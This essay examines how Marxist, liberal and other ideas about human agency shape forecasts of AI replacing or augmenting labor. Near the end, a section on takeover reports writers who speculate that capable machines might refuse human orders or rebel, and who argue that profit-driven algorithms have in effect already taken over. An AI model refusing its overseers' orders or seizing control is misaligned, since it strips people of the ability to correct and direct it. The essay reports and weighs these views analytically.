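# How Political and Religious Views of Human Agency Shape Forecasts of AI Autonomy

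## What does it mean for an ideology to shape an AI forecast?

Forecasts of AI autonomy estimate how much artificial intelligence will do without human direction, and how that will affect people's work and power. Forecasters who read the same technical news disagree widely. Some expect AI to make most human labor unnecessary, some expect it to make workers more productive without replacing them, and others worry that people will lose control of their societies altogether. Part of this disagreement is about the technology, but part may come from beliefs that Marxists, liberals, conservatives and religious believers held long before language models existed. These beliefs concern what work is, what kind of being can act on purpose, and whether people can shape history.

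Two recent statements show how much such a commitment can affect a forecast. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most mental work, within a few years. Yet he calls the idea that all jobs will disappear "just nonsense". IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) gives his reason, which is that purpose, context and meaning define a job, so the job will remain even if AI automates its skills and tasks. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy, expect machines at least as capable but conclude that virtually every human job will disappear. They give the example that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with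 nobody present.

The two sides have similar views of AI capability but disagree about what a job is. If a job is a bundle of tasks, a machine that does them all leaves nothing for the worker, whereas a job defined as a purpose that a person holds would remain. No test of an AI system will settle which description is right, though payroll data eventually might. Financial interests could also explain some of the disagreement, since Nvidia sells the chips and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs.

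An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how society works and should work, which a group shares and applies to new questions. Most ideologies include a theory of agency, which is a view of what enables a being to set goals and act on them, and of who or what shapes the course of history. Huang's remark about purpose is a small part of such a theory.

Four terms describe what AI might do to people. Replacement means that AI does a person's work without them, so demand for their labor falls. Augmentation means that AI makes a person's work more productive but the person is still needed. AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, suddenly or gradually, with or without a takeover. For example, a legislature loses influence if it passes laws it no longer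 understands on the advice of software it cannot check, even if the software has no goals of its own.

A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the evidence on a question. Everyone has priors, and a good one improves a forecast. Bias is error whose direction one can predict from something known about the forecaster. A socialist who expects AI to throw people out of work has a prior. It counts as a bias only if socialists repeatedly miss in the same direction, and nobody can show that without forecasts whose outcomes are known.

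### Where a theory of agency enters

A forecast about replacement or takeover depends on at least five smaller ones: what machines will be able to do, whether firms will adopt them, who gains when they do, whether the machines will have goals, and whether people can correct course. A theory of agency can influence each of these.

Even forecasts of AI capability, which seem purely technical, depend on a view of what human beings are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, working in teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander answered that evolution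 on the African savanna had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters, so there should be plenty of room for AI to surpass us. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise, which is that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people more capable. Alexander compares AI with people's biological abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with what people can do using their tools.

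Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from adoption. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the move from laboratory to economy into four stages. A language model is a capability, an AI code editor is a product, people making simple apps with it are early adopters, and adaptation comes when habits and organizations change around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Barnett and his co-authors think competition will overcome such institutional obstacles, because a nation that declines AI will fall far behind.

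AI can become capable of a task without replacing the people who do it, as has happened in radiology. In 2025, the British magazine Prospect reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told hospitals nine years earlier to stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and hired 55 percent more radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. This is only one hospital, and a growing hospital might have hired even more radiologists without AI, so the case is weaker evidence than people often take it to be. It does show that we can't conclude radiologists will be replaced just because a machine can read scans.

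Who gains from AI depends on factors outside the technology, including demand and ownership. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, accepts the usual distinction between technology that takes over a worker's task and technology that makes the worker better at it, but points out that this distinction predicts labor demand only if the rest of the economy doesn't change. Suppose AI halves the labor needed for each unit of some service. Employment there falls if sales rise by half, holds steady if they double, and grows if they triple. Ownership matters as well. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing about AI systems that act against human objectives, asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?", a question that Gans (2026) takes up with him in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. A forecaster who thinks of society as classes with opposed interests will ask this early, while one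 who thinks of it as individuals making bargains may never ask it.

Acemoglu also complains that people in the debate equate goal-driven, autonomous behavior with intelligence, although plants and insects behave this way and we would hardly call them intelligent. If he is right, a very intelligent system need not have goals, and a rather unintelligent one might pursue a goal stubbornly and do harm. Experts disagree about whether future AI will have goals of its own (the agent view) or not (the tool view). A tradition that ties goals to a soul, a living body or membership in a community starts closer to the tool view than one that regards a goal as a pattern in behavior.

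The last disagreement is over whether people can correct the course of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many places to intervene. Barnett and colleagues deny that anyone is in control. They compare humanity to a "roaring stream" running to the valley floor and say that dams only delay it.

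Small differences in judgment add up when they all point the same way. In a hypothetical case where an outcome needs five conditions to hold, a forecaster who gives each a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 59 percent overall. One who gives each 60 percent arrives at 8 percent. Two people can therefore disagree modestly about each condition and still reach very different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about their own assumptions, which they describe as so closely connected that if they are wrong, they expect to be wrong wholesale.

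### Will, should and is

People often conflate claims about what AI is, what it will do and what it should do. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about making all three. In their original essay, as quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In the next sentence, they describe AI as a tool that we "can and should remain in control of". Here "can" is a forecast and "should" expresses a value, and a reader who accepts one can easily end up accepting both.

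A statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shows how "should only assist" can become "will only assist". In May 2026 he wrote that his company wants "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". This is a wish, and to treat it as a forecast, a reader has to assume that OpenAI will stick to it when replacing people is more profitable, that its competitors will hold back too, that customers will use the tools as OpenAI hoped, and that demand for the workers' output will continue. Each assumption is a claim about how people behave under pressure. Tadepalli thinks no AI company can control that demand, and he accuses the companies of using the phrase because it sounds better than their actual plans.

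Forecasts of what will happen can also shape views about what should happen. Barnett and his co-authors argue under separate headings that full automation is inevitable and that it is desirable. They are right to separate the claims, since many inevitable things are bad. In a reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago accuses them of using the first claim to escape blame for the second. He adds that Marx called revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and that Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already sealed. The criticism is weaker than it seems, because Barnett and his co-authors leave the timing open and can therefore consistently recruit engineers to hasten an event they consider certain.

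Still, there is one legitimate way to infer what AI will do from what it should do. If enough people believe that AI ought to assist, and they pass laws and fund products accordingly, their belief helps make the forecast true. Narayanan and Kapoor have this in mind when they call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Such forecasts are harder to score, because a failure can mean either that the forecaster misread the world or that people didn't follow the prescription.

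### Who makes history?

The link about correcting course involves an old dispute over technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Its most famous statement comes from Marx, who wrote that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill a society with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner examined how much of that claim is true.

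Heilbroner first asked whether technology follows a fixed sequence. He thought it did, because different people often make the same discovery at the same time, technology seldom leaps ahead, and experts can roughly predict what is coming. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He saw two constraints behind this sequence. A society needs the knowledge to build a technology, and its industries need the skill to make it. James Watt lacked the second when he struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. Heilbroner then asked whether a given technology imposes a given society, and here he was more careful. He argued that machinery determines what kinds of workers and supervisors an economy needs, but not who rules. He wrote that the computer would certainly give us "the technician and the bureaucrat", but he would not say whether it would also bring the capitalist or the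 commissar.

Barnett and his co-authors rest much of their case on the same evidence, including the sociologist Robert Merton's work on simultaneous discovery, but they draw a far stronger conclusion, which the evidence doesn't support. Simultaneous discovery shows that inventions come quickly once the ingredients exist, but it is little evidence of what a society will do with those inventions. Heilbroner noted that Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine many centuries before anyone ran a mill on one, and Drago makes a similar point with the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but never on carts.

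Barnett and his co-authors also make a narrower, more plausible claim that societies can refuse a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons. Drago objects that no case could disprove this, because anything a society managed to refuse will be judged afterwards to have been insufficiently advantageous. His objection has some force for the historical cases. The claim about AI is easier to test, since it would count against the claim if economies that kept people in the work grew faster than those that removed them.

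Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular era, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which technical change is unchecked and the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary. On this account, the stream and its valley describe a society with weak public control over technology, and that society could strengthen its control. Unger and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They find an "implicit technological determinism" in Silicon Valley's main program for AI, which assumes that AI has an inner logic favoring automation. They attribute the preference for automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science.

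In a passage quoted on the blog The Frailest Thing, Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) asks "What governs?" instead of political thought's usual question, "Who governs?" Winner, a political theorist, wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that rule it no matter who holds office. He was critical of the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who thought technology had already largely escaped human control, but he described how people could lose that control without deciding to. The Society Pages, a sociology site, summarizes what he called technological drift, in which people gradually commit themselves to technical systems without noticing how hard the commitment will be to undo. Mars Hill Audio gives his term for a related process, reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. An example would be a school that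 teaches whatever its grading software can grade. Through such processes, people could be disempowered by AI that has no goals of its own, a possibility that forecasters will miss if they ask only whether AI will "want" power.

### Two pictures of human nature

Whether people can govern their machines depends partly on what people are like, and the economist Thomas Sowell's *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) offers the most useful vocabulary for discussing that. Sowell asked why the same people keep opposing each other on unrelated issues, and concluded that they start from different visions. A vision is "a sense of causation", a hunch about how the world works that comes before any theory. Much like a prior, it fills the large gaps in what a person knows. He notes that a person may act one way where he has real knowledge and the opposite way where he relies on an untested vision. An AI engineer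 knows the first link of a forecast well, but may rely on vision like everyone else when predicting wages and politics.

Sowell sorted visions into two families. The constrained vision takes human selfishness and ignorance as fixed. Adam Smith imagined a humane European who would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China, but would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Smith looked for incentives that would make this man useful to others without improving his character, and he expected trade-offs rather than solutions. The unconstrained vision holds that people can come to do right because it is right. William Godwin wrote in 1793 that rewards and punishments held back this improvement and that bad institutions cause most of our misery. Believers in the constrained vision therefore look for the special causes of peace and wealth,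 while believers in the unconstrained vision look for those of war and poverty.

Applying this to AI is an inference, and a vision influences particular steps in a forecast without determining its conclusion. Someone with a constrained vision will give little weight to Altman's good intentions and a lot to firms' incentives. That person may trust markets to find new uses for people, as they have before, or may conclude that no person or machine should hold so much power, which was the reasoning behind the checks and balances in the American Constitution. Someone with an unconstrained vision will expect society to be able to redirect AI, and may therefore be more alarmed by the people now directing it.

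The visions also don't match the political parties. Sowell calls Marxism a hybrid, constrained about much of the past and unconstrained about much of the future, though Lawrence Kupers's hostile review, *Unconstrained Ideology*, puts it on the unconstrained side and lines up the two visions roughly with right and left. A friendlier review from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) points out that Godwin agreed with Smith about private property and free markets, and that some libertarians mix the two visions. Kupers's sharper objection is that the constrained vision explains the survival of institutions by the fact that they work, but its only evidence that they work is that they survived, so it can't be used to predict which institutions will prevail. This objection also raises a concern about forecasts that society will absorb AI because it absorbed earlier machines.

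Each tradition also contains opposed camps. Most Marxists reject the reading of Marx in which machines drive history, but a minority defends it. Some conservatives trust the market with new machines, while others want to protect settled ways of life from both. Liberals can prize the freedom to build a technology or the freedom of the people it would displace, and believers who share a scripture can disagree about whether a talking machine is more than a machine. The socialist magazine Jacobin has published a writer who takes both labor replacement and existential risk seriously, and its *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) treats the AI industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing either. Knowing that a forecaster is a socialist therefore helps predict which questions that person will ask first, but is much less help in predicting the answers.

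## What do Marxists and the wider left expect machines to do to labor?

Marxist forecasts of AI start from a description of human work. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx writes that a bee builds its cells better than many architects build, but that even the worst architect "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". On this view, human labor follows a plan the worker already has in mind, and people develop their own powers by doing it. A loom that weaves faster than any weaver doesn't labor in this sense, because it carries out somebody else's plan.

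Marx combined this picture with a theory of value he adopted from Adam Smith and David Ricardo. In this theory, a good's value is the amount of labor a society needs to produce it, not its usefulness. Marx thought value governed prices, though only loosely for any single good. As a machine wears out, it passes on to its products the labor that went into building it, and no more. If an oven took 1,000 hours of labor to build and cooks 100,000 meals, it adds a hundredth of an hour to each. A cook, however, can add more than the value of what she lives on. If those goods take four hours to produce and she works for eight, the other four hours go to her employer. Marx called this extra value "surplus value" and thought it was the source of profit.

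AI fits the idea of stored labor rather literally, since language models learn from what people have already written. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* blames the threat to office jobs on the "theft by AI of all past intellectual labor".

In the machinery chapter of *Capital Volume One*, Marx quotes John Stuart Mill's doubt that inventions had ever lightened anyone's toil, and answers that this was never the aim. He argues that employers use machinery to make goods cheaper, including the goods workers live on. Workers then spend less of the day covering their own wages and more of it producing profit for the employer.

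In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles retells an old dispute about whether workers displaced by machines find other jobs. According to what Marx called compensation theory, they do, because machines lower prices, customers spend the savings on other things, and workers are needed to make those things and the machines. Marx replied that building the machines can't employ everyone they displace, because a machine that took as much labor to build as it saved would not be worth buying. He allowed that new industries, public works and domestic service might employ the rest, but nothing guaranteed it. Workers left over join the industrial reserve army, the pool of unemployed people whose availability holds down everyone else's wages.

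Many readers take this as a prophecy of mass unemployment. The libertarian Mises Wire article *Artificial Intelligence Hammers in the Final Nail in Karl Marx's Coffin* attributes to Marx the idea of a "permanent" reserve army and objects that history moved in the opposite direction. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* instead contrasts Marx with Ricardo, who saw technological unemployment as a serious threat. It argues that Marx thought high levels of it impossible within capitalism, even with technology as advanced as AI. Teles's account helps explain how both readings arose. Employers mechanize most eagerly when the reserve army is small and labor is scarce, and the workers they displace refill it. The reserve army can therefore restrain wages for centuries without growing, so two centuries of high employment count against the prophecy but not against this mechanism.

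Marx's most quoted pages on automation come from notebooks he never published, which editors named the *Grundrisse*. He wrote the pages, known as the "Fragment on Machines", in February 1858, but *Marx against Marx* explains that their title comes from a 1964 Italian translation. The title fits poorly because Marx was describing a single automatic system that replaces separate machines. This system has "numerous mechanical and intellectual organs", and workers are merely its "conscious linkages". Some pages later, Marx writes that the human being steps aside to become "watchman and regulator" of production. In a passage collected by For Work / Against Work, he adds that once direct labor is no longer the great source of wealth, labor time "ceases and must cease to be its measure".

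These images support opposite forecasts. People who are linkages in an automaton have lost control of their work, while people who watch over machines might have most of the day free. Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response* describes a Marxist brain with two sides, one eager to seize capitalist inventions for their future uses and the other focused on the harm they do now.

### Automation and the rate of profit

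The most distinctive Marxist forecast is that automation will undermine the profits that drive it. Marx's formula for the rate of profit is

r = s / (c + v)

Here c, constant capital, is what owners spend on machinery, buildings and materials, v, variable capital, is what they spend on wages, and s is surplus value. Suppose owners invest 80 in constant capital and 20 in wages, and workers produce a surplus equal to their wages. The rate of profit is 20 / (80 + 20), or 20 percent. If automation changes the mix to 95 and 5 and the surplus still equals wages, the rate falls to 5 / (95 + 5), or 5 percent. It falls because employers take the same share of each worker's day but employ less labor. To restore the rate to 20 percent, the remaining workers would have to produce a surplus of four times their wages, or the constant capital would have to cost 20 instead of 95.

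Branko Milanovic (2026) applies the formula to AI in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*. He explains that each firm gains by automating before its rivals, but when all of them automate, they shrink the surplus they all depend on. The Marxist economists Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman expected this in the early twentieth century. In a fully automated economy, surplus value and profit would be zero, and nobody would invest.

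Milanovic doesn't think things will get that far. He expects automation to create demand for things that people do better than AI, or that customers prefer to get from people, such as nursing, coaching, fine cooking and ice skating. A second, labor-intensive sector would grow beside the automated one and keep up its profits. Suppose the automated sector invests 95 in machinery and 5 in wages, while the labor-intensive sector invests 20 and 80. If surplus equals wages in each, together they produce a surplus of 85 on an investment of 200. Capital moves toward whichever sector earns more until both earn the same rate, 42.5 percent. The automated sector then makes 42.5 on its 100, although its own workers produced a surplus of only 5.

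This forecast, that machines will replace people in some occupations while demand for people grows in others, depends on tastes. One reader replied to Milanovic that children who grow up with AI-made writing and music may never learn to prefer the human kind, so the second group of occupations could shrink with each generation. Another reader disputed his further claim that a workless economy would fail even in mainstream economics because nobody would have wages to spend. Citing the economist Michał Kalecki, this reader pointed out that profits equal investment plus what capitalists consume. Owners could therefore be one another's customers, even if nobody earned wages.

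Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns the profit argument into a model over time. Song separates the share of work that AI could do from the share that firms have actually handed to it. The first rises as AI improves. The second moves toward it, slowly while AI costs more than wages and quickly once it costs less. Human labor shrinks if AI takes over the remaining human work faster than the total amount of work grows. If AI takes 5 percent of what is left in a year, for example, the total has to grow by 5 percent to make up for it. Song illustrates the model with invented numbers, which give this path:

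| Stage | Work AI could do | Work AI does | Human labor (start = 100) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18% | 0% | 100 | 86% |
| AI costs the same as wages | 90% | 16% | 114 | 78% |
| AI could do 99% of work | 99% | 88% | 18 | 25% |
| AI does 99% of work | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.6 | 5% |

In this example, when AI costs the same as labor, it could do 90 percent of the work but does only 16 percent. Most of the change then happens quickly, and anyone who extrapolated from the early period would badly underestimate it.

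The collapse in profits is less secure. Song lets AI become almost free but holds the value of existing buildings and equipment fixed, so by the end there is hardly any labor relative to that value. If automation also made buildings and equipment cheaper, in proportion to the fall in labor, profits would not collapse under the formula. Marx counted cheaper machinery among the forces that slow the decline. The model's result therefore follows from Marx's premises plus one further assumption, and it is not independent evidence for those premises.

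Other Marxists use the same formula to explain why companies are investing in AI now. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* interprets the boom as a gamble that companies are taking in response to an existing crisis of low profits. It points to the boom's uncertain returns and growing dependence on credit.

Automation may also stop well short of the limit because human labor is cheap. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, doubts Goldman Sachs's 2023 claim that 300 million jobs could disappear. He notes that clothing firms moved production to countries such as Bangladesh, where wages are low and factories barely automated, rather than eliminate textile workers. His claim that humans "always end up costing less than machines" goes too far, since mechanical diggers replaced the laborers who built the railways. But he is right that low wages can hold back automation,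 though this protects jobs only while they remain badly paid. It also explains why a machine can exist for decades before anyone finds it worth buying.

### Cheaper workers instead of fewer

Low pay is also at the center of the forecast that AI will mainly deskill and discipline workers. Teles expects employers to use AI to simplify work and pay less for it. He thinks building data centers and power supplies is arguably creating more jobs than AI destroys, and he regards talk of a jobs apocalypse as marketing by AI companies. He compares it with the computer scare of the 1990s and a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Both warnings coincided with mass unemployment, which he blames on recessions and austerity.

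The idea draws heavily on Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Jacobin's *How Work Got So Bad* (2026) recounts how Braverman combined Marx's concepts with a study of scientific management, in which managers analyze a job and divide it into simple steps. Managers keep the architect's task of imagining the work and leave workers to carry it out like the bee. Eliana Como extends the argument to AI in International Viewpoint's *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, calling AI an extreme version of Taylorism, the original system of scientific management.

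This outcome doesn't fit neatly under replacement or augmentation. A claims adjuster who once judged each case might now approve what software recommends. She handles more cases and her employer still needs a person in the job, so AI has augmented her. But a new hire could learn the job in a week, so her pay will fall.

AI doesn't have to be good at a job to weaken the person who does it. The Australian magazine Overland describes simulations of work as a "standing reserve army of would-be scabs", always available at lower cost and to a lower standard. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, the sociologist Alex Hanna tells Hayes (2026) that AI is a "cudgel against the working class". The threat of replacement works only as long as workers believe it, and they would presumably stop believing it after many empty threats.

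Early figures give the deskilling forecast some support. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports a study by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, who found that real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), emphasizes a result that looks more like replacement. Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fields fell 16 percent in just over a year. Both comparisons could reflect other changes in the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring. Even if AI caused both changes, they wouldn't show which forecast is right, because a reserve army of beginners who can't find work would also make it harder for those with jobs to ask for higher pay.

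In *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'*, a Chinese contribution to the debate, Li (2026) is far more hopeful about skill. "General intellect" is Marx's term in the Fragment for a society's accumulated knowledge as a productive force. Li expects research, invention, art and teaching to become the primary forms of labor. Braverman saw capitalism taking the architect's part away from workers, but Li expects most workers to become architects. However, AI companies aim to automate this same knowledge work. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months. If he is even half right, Li needs to explain why AI would help with the new labor without also doing it.

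### Can a machine create value?

In Marx's theory, value describes how a society of buyers and sellers counts human labor, so the claim that machines create no value does not imply that they will always need us. AI could add nothing to this count and still be able to write a contract or drive a truck. Song's model assumes both that AI can eventually do nearly all work and that it never creates any value. Pasquinelli (2026) makes a related observation in *Vectors for Workers*, that value theories of automation usually remain "agnostic to its design".

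In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) tests Marx's theory by imagining a taxi driver in a closed box. Passengers state their destination and pay by card. When the company replaces the driver with a robot that costs the same and drives the same way, the company's profits don't change, so the robot seems to produce the surplus that the driver did. Wright defends Marx but thinks most Marxist answers to this example fail. Replying that value is a social relation only restates the theory that the example challenges. Marx's contrast between the architect, who plans before building, and the bee doesn't help either, because animals and robots also pursue goals of a kind, and the company earns the same fare whatever happens inside the box.

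Wright's own answer is that Marx was explaining changes in profit over time. Suppose one taxi firm has switched to robots and its rival has kept human drivers when demand for restaurant deliveries rises sharply. The human drivers notice and start delivering food between passenger trips, while the robots keep driving taxis. He concludes that people have "universal causal powers", because they can find ways to work harder or smarter in any job, and that machines have only particular powers.

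This makes the theory specific enough to be wrong. An AI system that reads sales data can now suggest a delivery service too, so the example no longer separates people from machines as cleanly as it did in 2021. Wright foresaw this problem. He expects future "hybrid capital" that can produce new surplus value for a while before becoming obsolete, and he sees no technical barrier to machines that eventually match us. Regardless of AI progress, the example shows that inventive workers can raise profits, but not that only they can.

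In *Humans, Robots and Values*, Renaud and Cockshott (2016) drop Marx's line between people and other animals altogether. They point out that chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and that spiders placed on top of one pencil worked out a route to an insect on another. In their view, people are distinctive because they combine hands, language and the ability to read other minds, which lets them turn to almost any task and makes them "universal robots". The steam engine could replace the horse because a horse can pull but can't spin thread or tend a sail.

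They think this versatility explains why labor governs prices. As evidence, they cite studies in which the labor that goes into an industry's output correlates with its sales at over 95 percent. Much of that correlation would appear under any theory, because large industries both employ more people and sell more. If they are right that labor governs prices because people are the only all-purpose input, labor will stop governing prices once there is another.

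Renaud and Cockshott develop this point with a model by the mathematician John von Neumann, which treats labor as one more product, made from food and clothing. The mathematics stays the same if robots replace the workers. Suppose 100 robots wear out after a year, but during that year they build 110 new ones and replace all the materials and energy they use. Their owner gains 10 percent without hiring anyone. Marx's formula gives a profit of zero, since there are no wages and no surplus value, but the owner still has ten more robots and every reason to continue. A defender of the formula can answer that such an economy would no longer be capitalist. That may be true, but then the forecast that automation will end capitalism depends partly on how capitalism is defined.

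Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff explore the same possibility in their book *Inhuman Power* (2019). Kjøsen's argument about "perfect machines" is that a machine with general intelligence would be more like a worker than a tool. It could then create value as workers do, and capital could survive without people. Marxists can therefore start from the same texts and conclude either that full automation would end capitalism or that it would let capitalism continue without us. They disagree about whether labor is special by definition or because people can do things that machines, so far, can't.

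### The left's doubt that language models understand

Much of the left doesn't expect machines of that kind. Dan Kagan-Kans documents this attitude in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing language models as systems that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". This evidence covers prominent writers and magazines, not left-wing voters, and Kagan-Kans names exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders and the policy writer Matt Bruenig.

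He traces the view to the linguist Emily Bender. In 2021 she and three co-authors, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce plausible language without knowing what it means. The phrase rests on her argument that a model trained only on text is given the form of language but not the things words refer to. Someone who memorized a library in an unknown script, with no pictures or translations, might learn which signs follow which and still not know which one means "rain". Bender concludes that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

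None of this comes from Marx. Bender's argument resembles his comparison of the architect and the bee, since both deny that a performance shows there is a mind behind it, but Marx was describing human labor and Bender is describing what text can teach. A Marxist can consistently reject her view, as Song does by assuming nearly unlimited capability. In the Fragment, Marx even called the machine a "virtuoso" that possesses skill in the worker's place.

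As a forecast, the argument from meaning has the same weakness as the argument from value. Bender's claim holds in principle, so no improvement in performance could refute it, and for the same reason we can't use it to predict how good performance will get. Concluding that AI won't replace translators also requires the premise that a system without understanding can't give customers an acceptable translation. Kagan-Kans adds that predicting text across millions of cases may force a model to build representations of the world, and that developers now also train models to work through problems step by step.

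He is less fair when he finds it contradictory to hold both that AI doesn't work and that bosses will replace people with it. An employer can replace a copywriter with AI and accept worse copy. The Washington Post report that Overland quotes found companies for which "the cost-cutting is worth a drop in quality". Bender and Hanna themselves predict that AI won't replace your job but will make it much worse. Teles expects something similar, for different reasons.

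People on the left replied quickly. A self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover" at Aftermath objected that every leftist they knew was enthusiastic about high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that Kagan-Kans treated generative AI as the only technology that matters. Another response is titled *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. A commenter under the original article argued that complaining about workloads, the environment and the use of people's data without consent is a way of engaging with AI. That is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't address whether the left has misjudged what the systems can do. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, a progressive, accepts part of the criticism. She thinks her side could still define the politics of AI but needs to "get our story straight".

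### Takeover by machines, owners or capital

People who regard AI as autocomplete see little reason to discuss an AI takeover and worry instead about what people do with an overrated product. Those who expect automation to destroy profits also doubt a takeover, but because they think investors would stop funding automation before machines ran the economy. Losing investors would not stop a government that builds AI for military purposes, or the robot owner who gains ten robots a year and needs no outside money.

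Writers who emphasize deskilling tend to think that talk of machines taking power hides the people who already have it. In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) objects to asking how "we" should use technology, because capitalists will mostly decide, in their own interests. He prefers Lenin's question, "who, whom?" Jason Resnikoff, in Brave New Europe's *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, similarly warns against imagining that "the machines themselves are the agents of change". These writers forecast that workers will be disempowered without a machine takeover, by losing their bargaining power, a loss that other traditions also fear. They are persuasive about who decides today, but it doesn't follow that the same people will still decide once they rely on systems they can't check.

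Marxists who think machines could match human versatility see a takeover as a serious possibility. Renaud and Cockshott expect the wealthy would then see no point in maintaining a working population, which would threaten human survival even if every robot obeyed its owner. They also suggest that robots able to do everything we do would need an inner life as complex as ours, and might rebel. Wright likewise expects machines that were our equals to refuse our orders, although he hopes they would put us "to gentle pasture". All three writers assume that machines would acquire motives along with abilities, but they give little argument for it.

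In one Marxist view, the runaway agent already exists and is capital. Marx compared capitalists to masked actors in Greek drama, playing a role that competition dictates. Renaud and Cockshott think a computer could play that role just as well, and that trading algorithms already do. A network of computers following profit-maximizing rules performs the same computation as a network of people following them, but at a different speed. Many people blamed algorithmic trading for the 1987 stock market crash. Renaud and Cockshott write that, given how many lives such crashes affect, one could argue that "the robots already took over" decades ago.

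This conflicts with Dillow's and Resnikoff's picture. If capitalists choose how to use AI, different owners could choose differently. In AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, for example, the political scientist Alex Williams says that full automation on the left's terms would put AI under the people's direction, presumably through the state or an international body. But if competition forces owners to automate, a government that competes with other governments will be under similar pressure, so a change of owner may make little difference.

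The comparison between capital and a runaway AI is limited because markets still need people to do the work, buy the goods and enforce the contracts. Strikes and laws can therefore interrupt them. In the economy of robots that Renaud and Cockshott describe, strikes could not stop production. Someone who believes that capital escaped human control long ago still has reason to worry about AI, because it could remove the dependence on workers that has let people resist capital.

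## What do liberals expect of work and freedom under AI?

Liberals look to individual rights and to institutions that citizens can reform, while Marxists look to workers' power to stop production. "Liberal" here has its older philosophical sense, which covers both free-market and left-leaning views. Liberalism centers on a person who chooses goals, makes agreements with others and changes plans that go badly. John Locke wrote in 1689 that everyone has "a property in his own person", so people own their labor and may sell it, but nobody may own them. A century later, Immanuel Kant argued that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. He held that a person has dignity instead of a price, so on his view an employer can replace someone's work but not the person.

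In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, because what people become matters as well as what they produce. His argument is about what we should do with such machines, and it gives no reason to think employers would turn them down.

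Mill also thought that societies could choose how to share what they make. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he compared the laws of production to physical truths but called distribution "a matter of human institution solely". On this view, a country can adopt a new machine and still decide who benefits.

Liberals disagree about how much the state should decide. Market liberals such as Friedrich Hayek think people are free when nobody coerces them, and they want the state mainly to enforce general rules of property and contract. Egalitarian liberals follow John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which rules people would accept if they didn't know what talents or wealth they would have. He concluded that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. A market liberal may call workers free if they can refuse any job, but an egalitarian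 also asks what they would live on if they refused.

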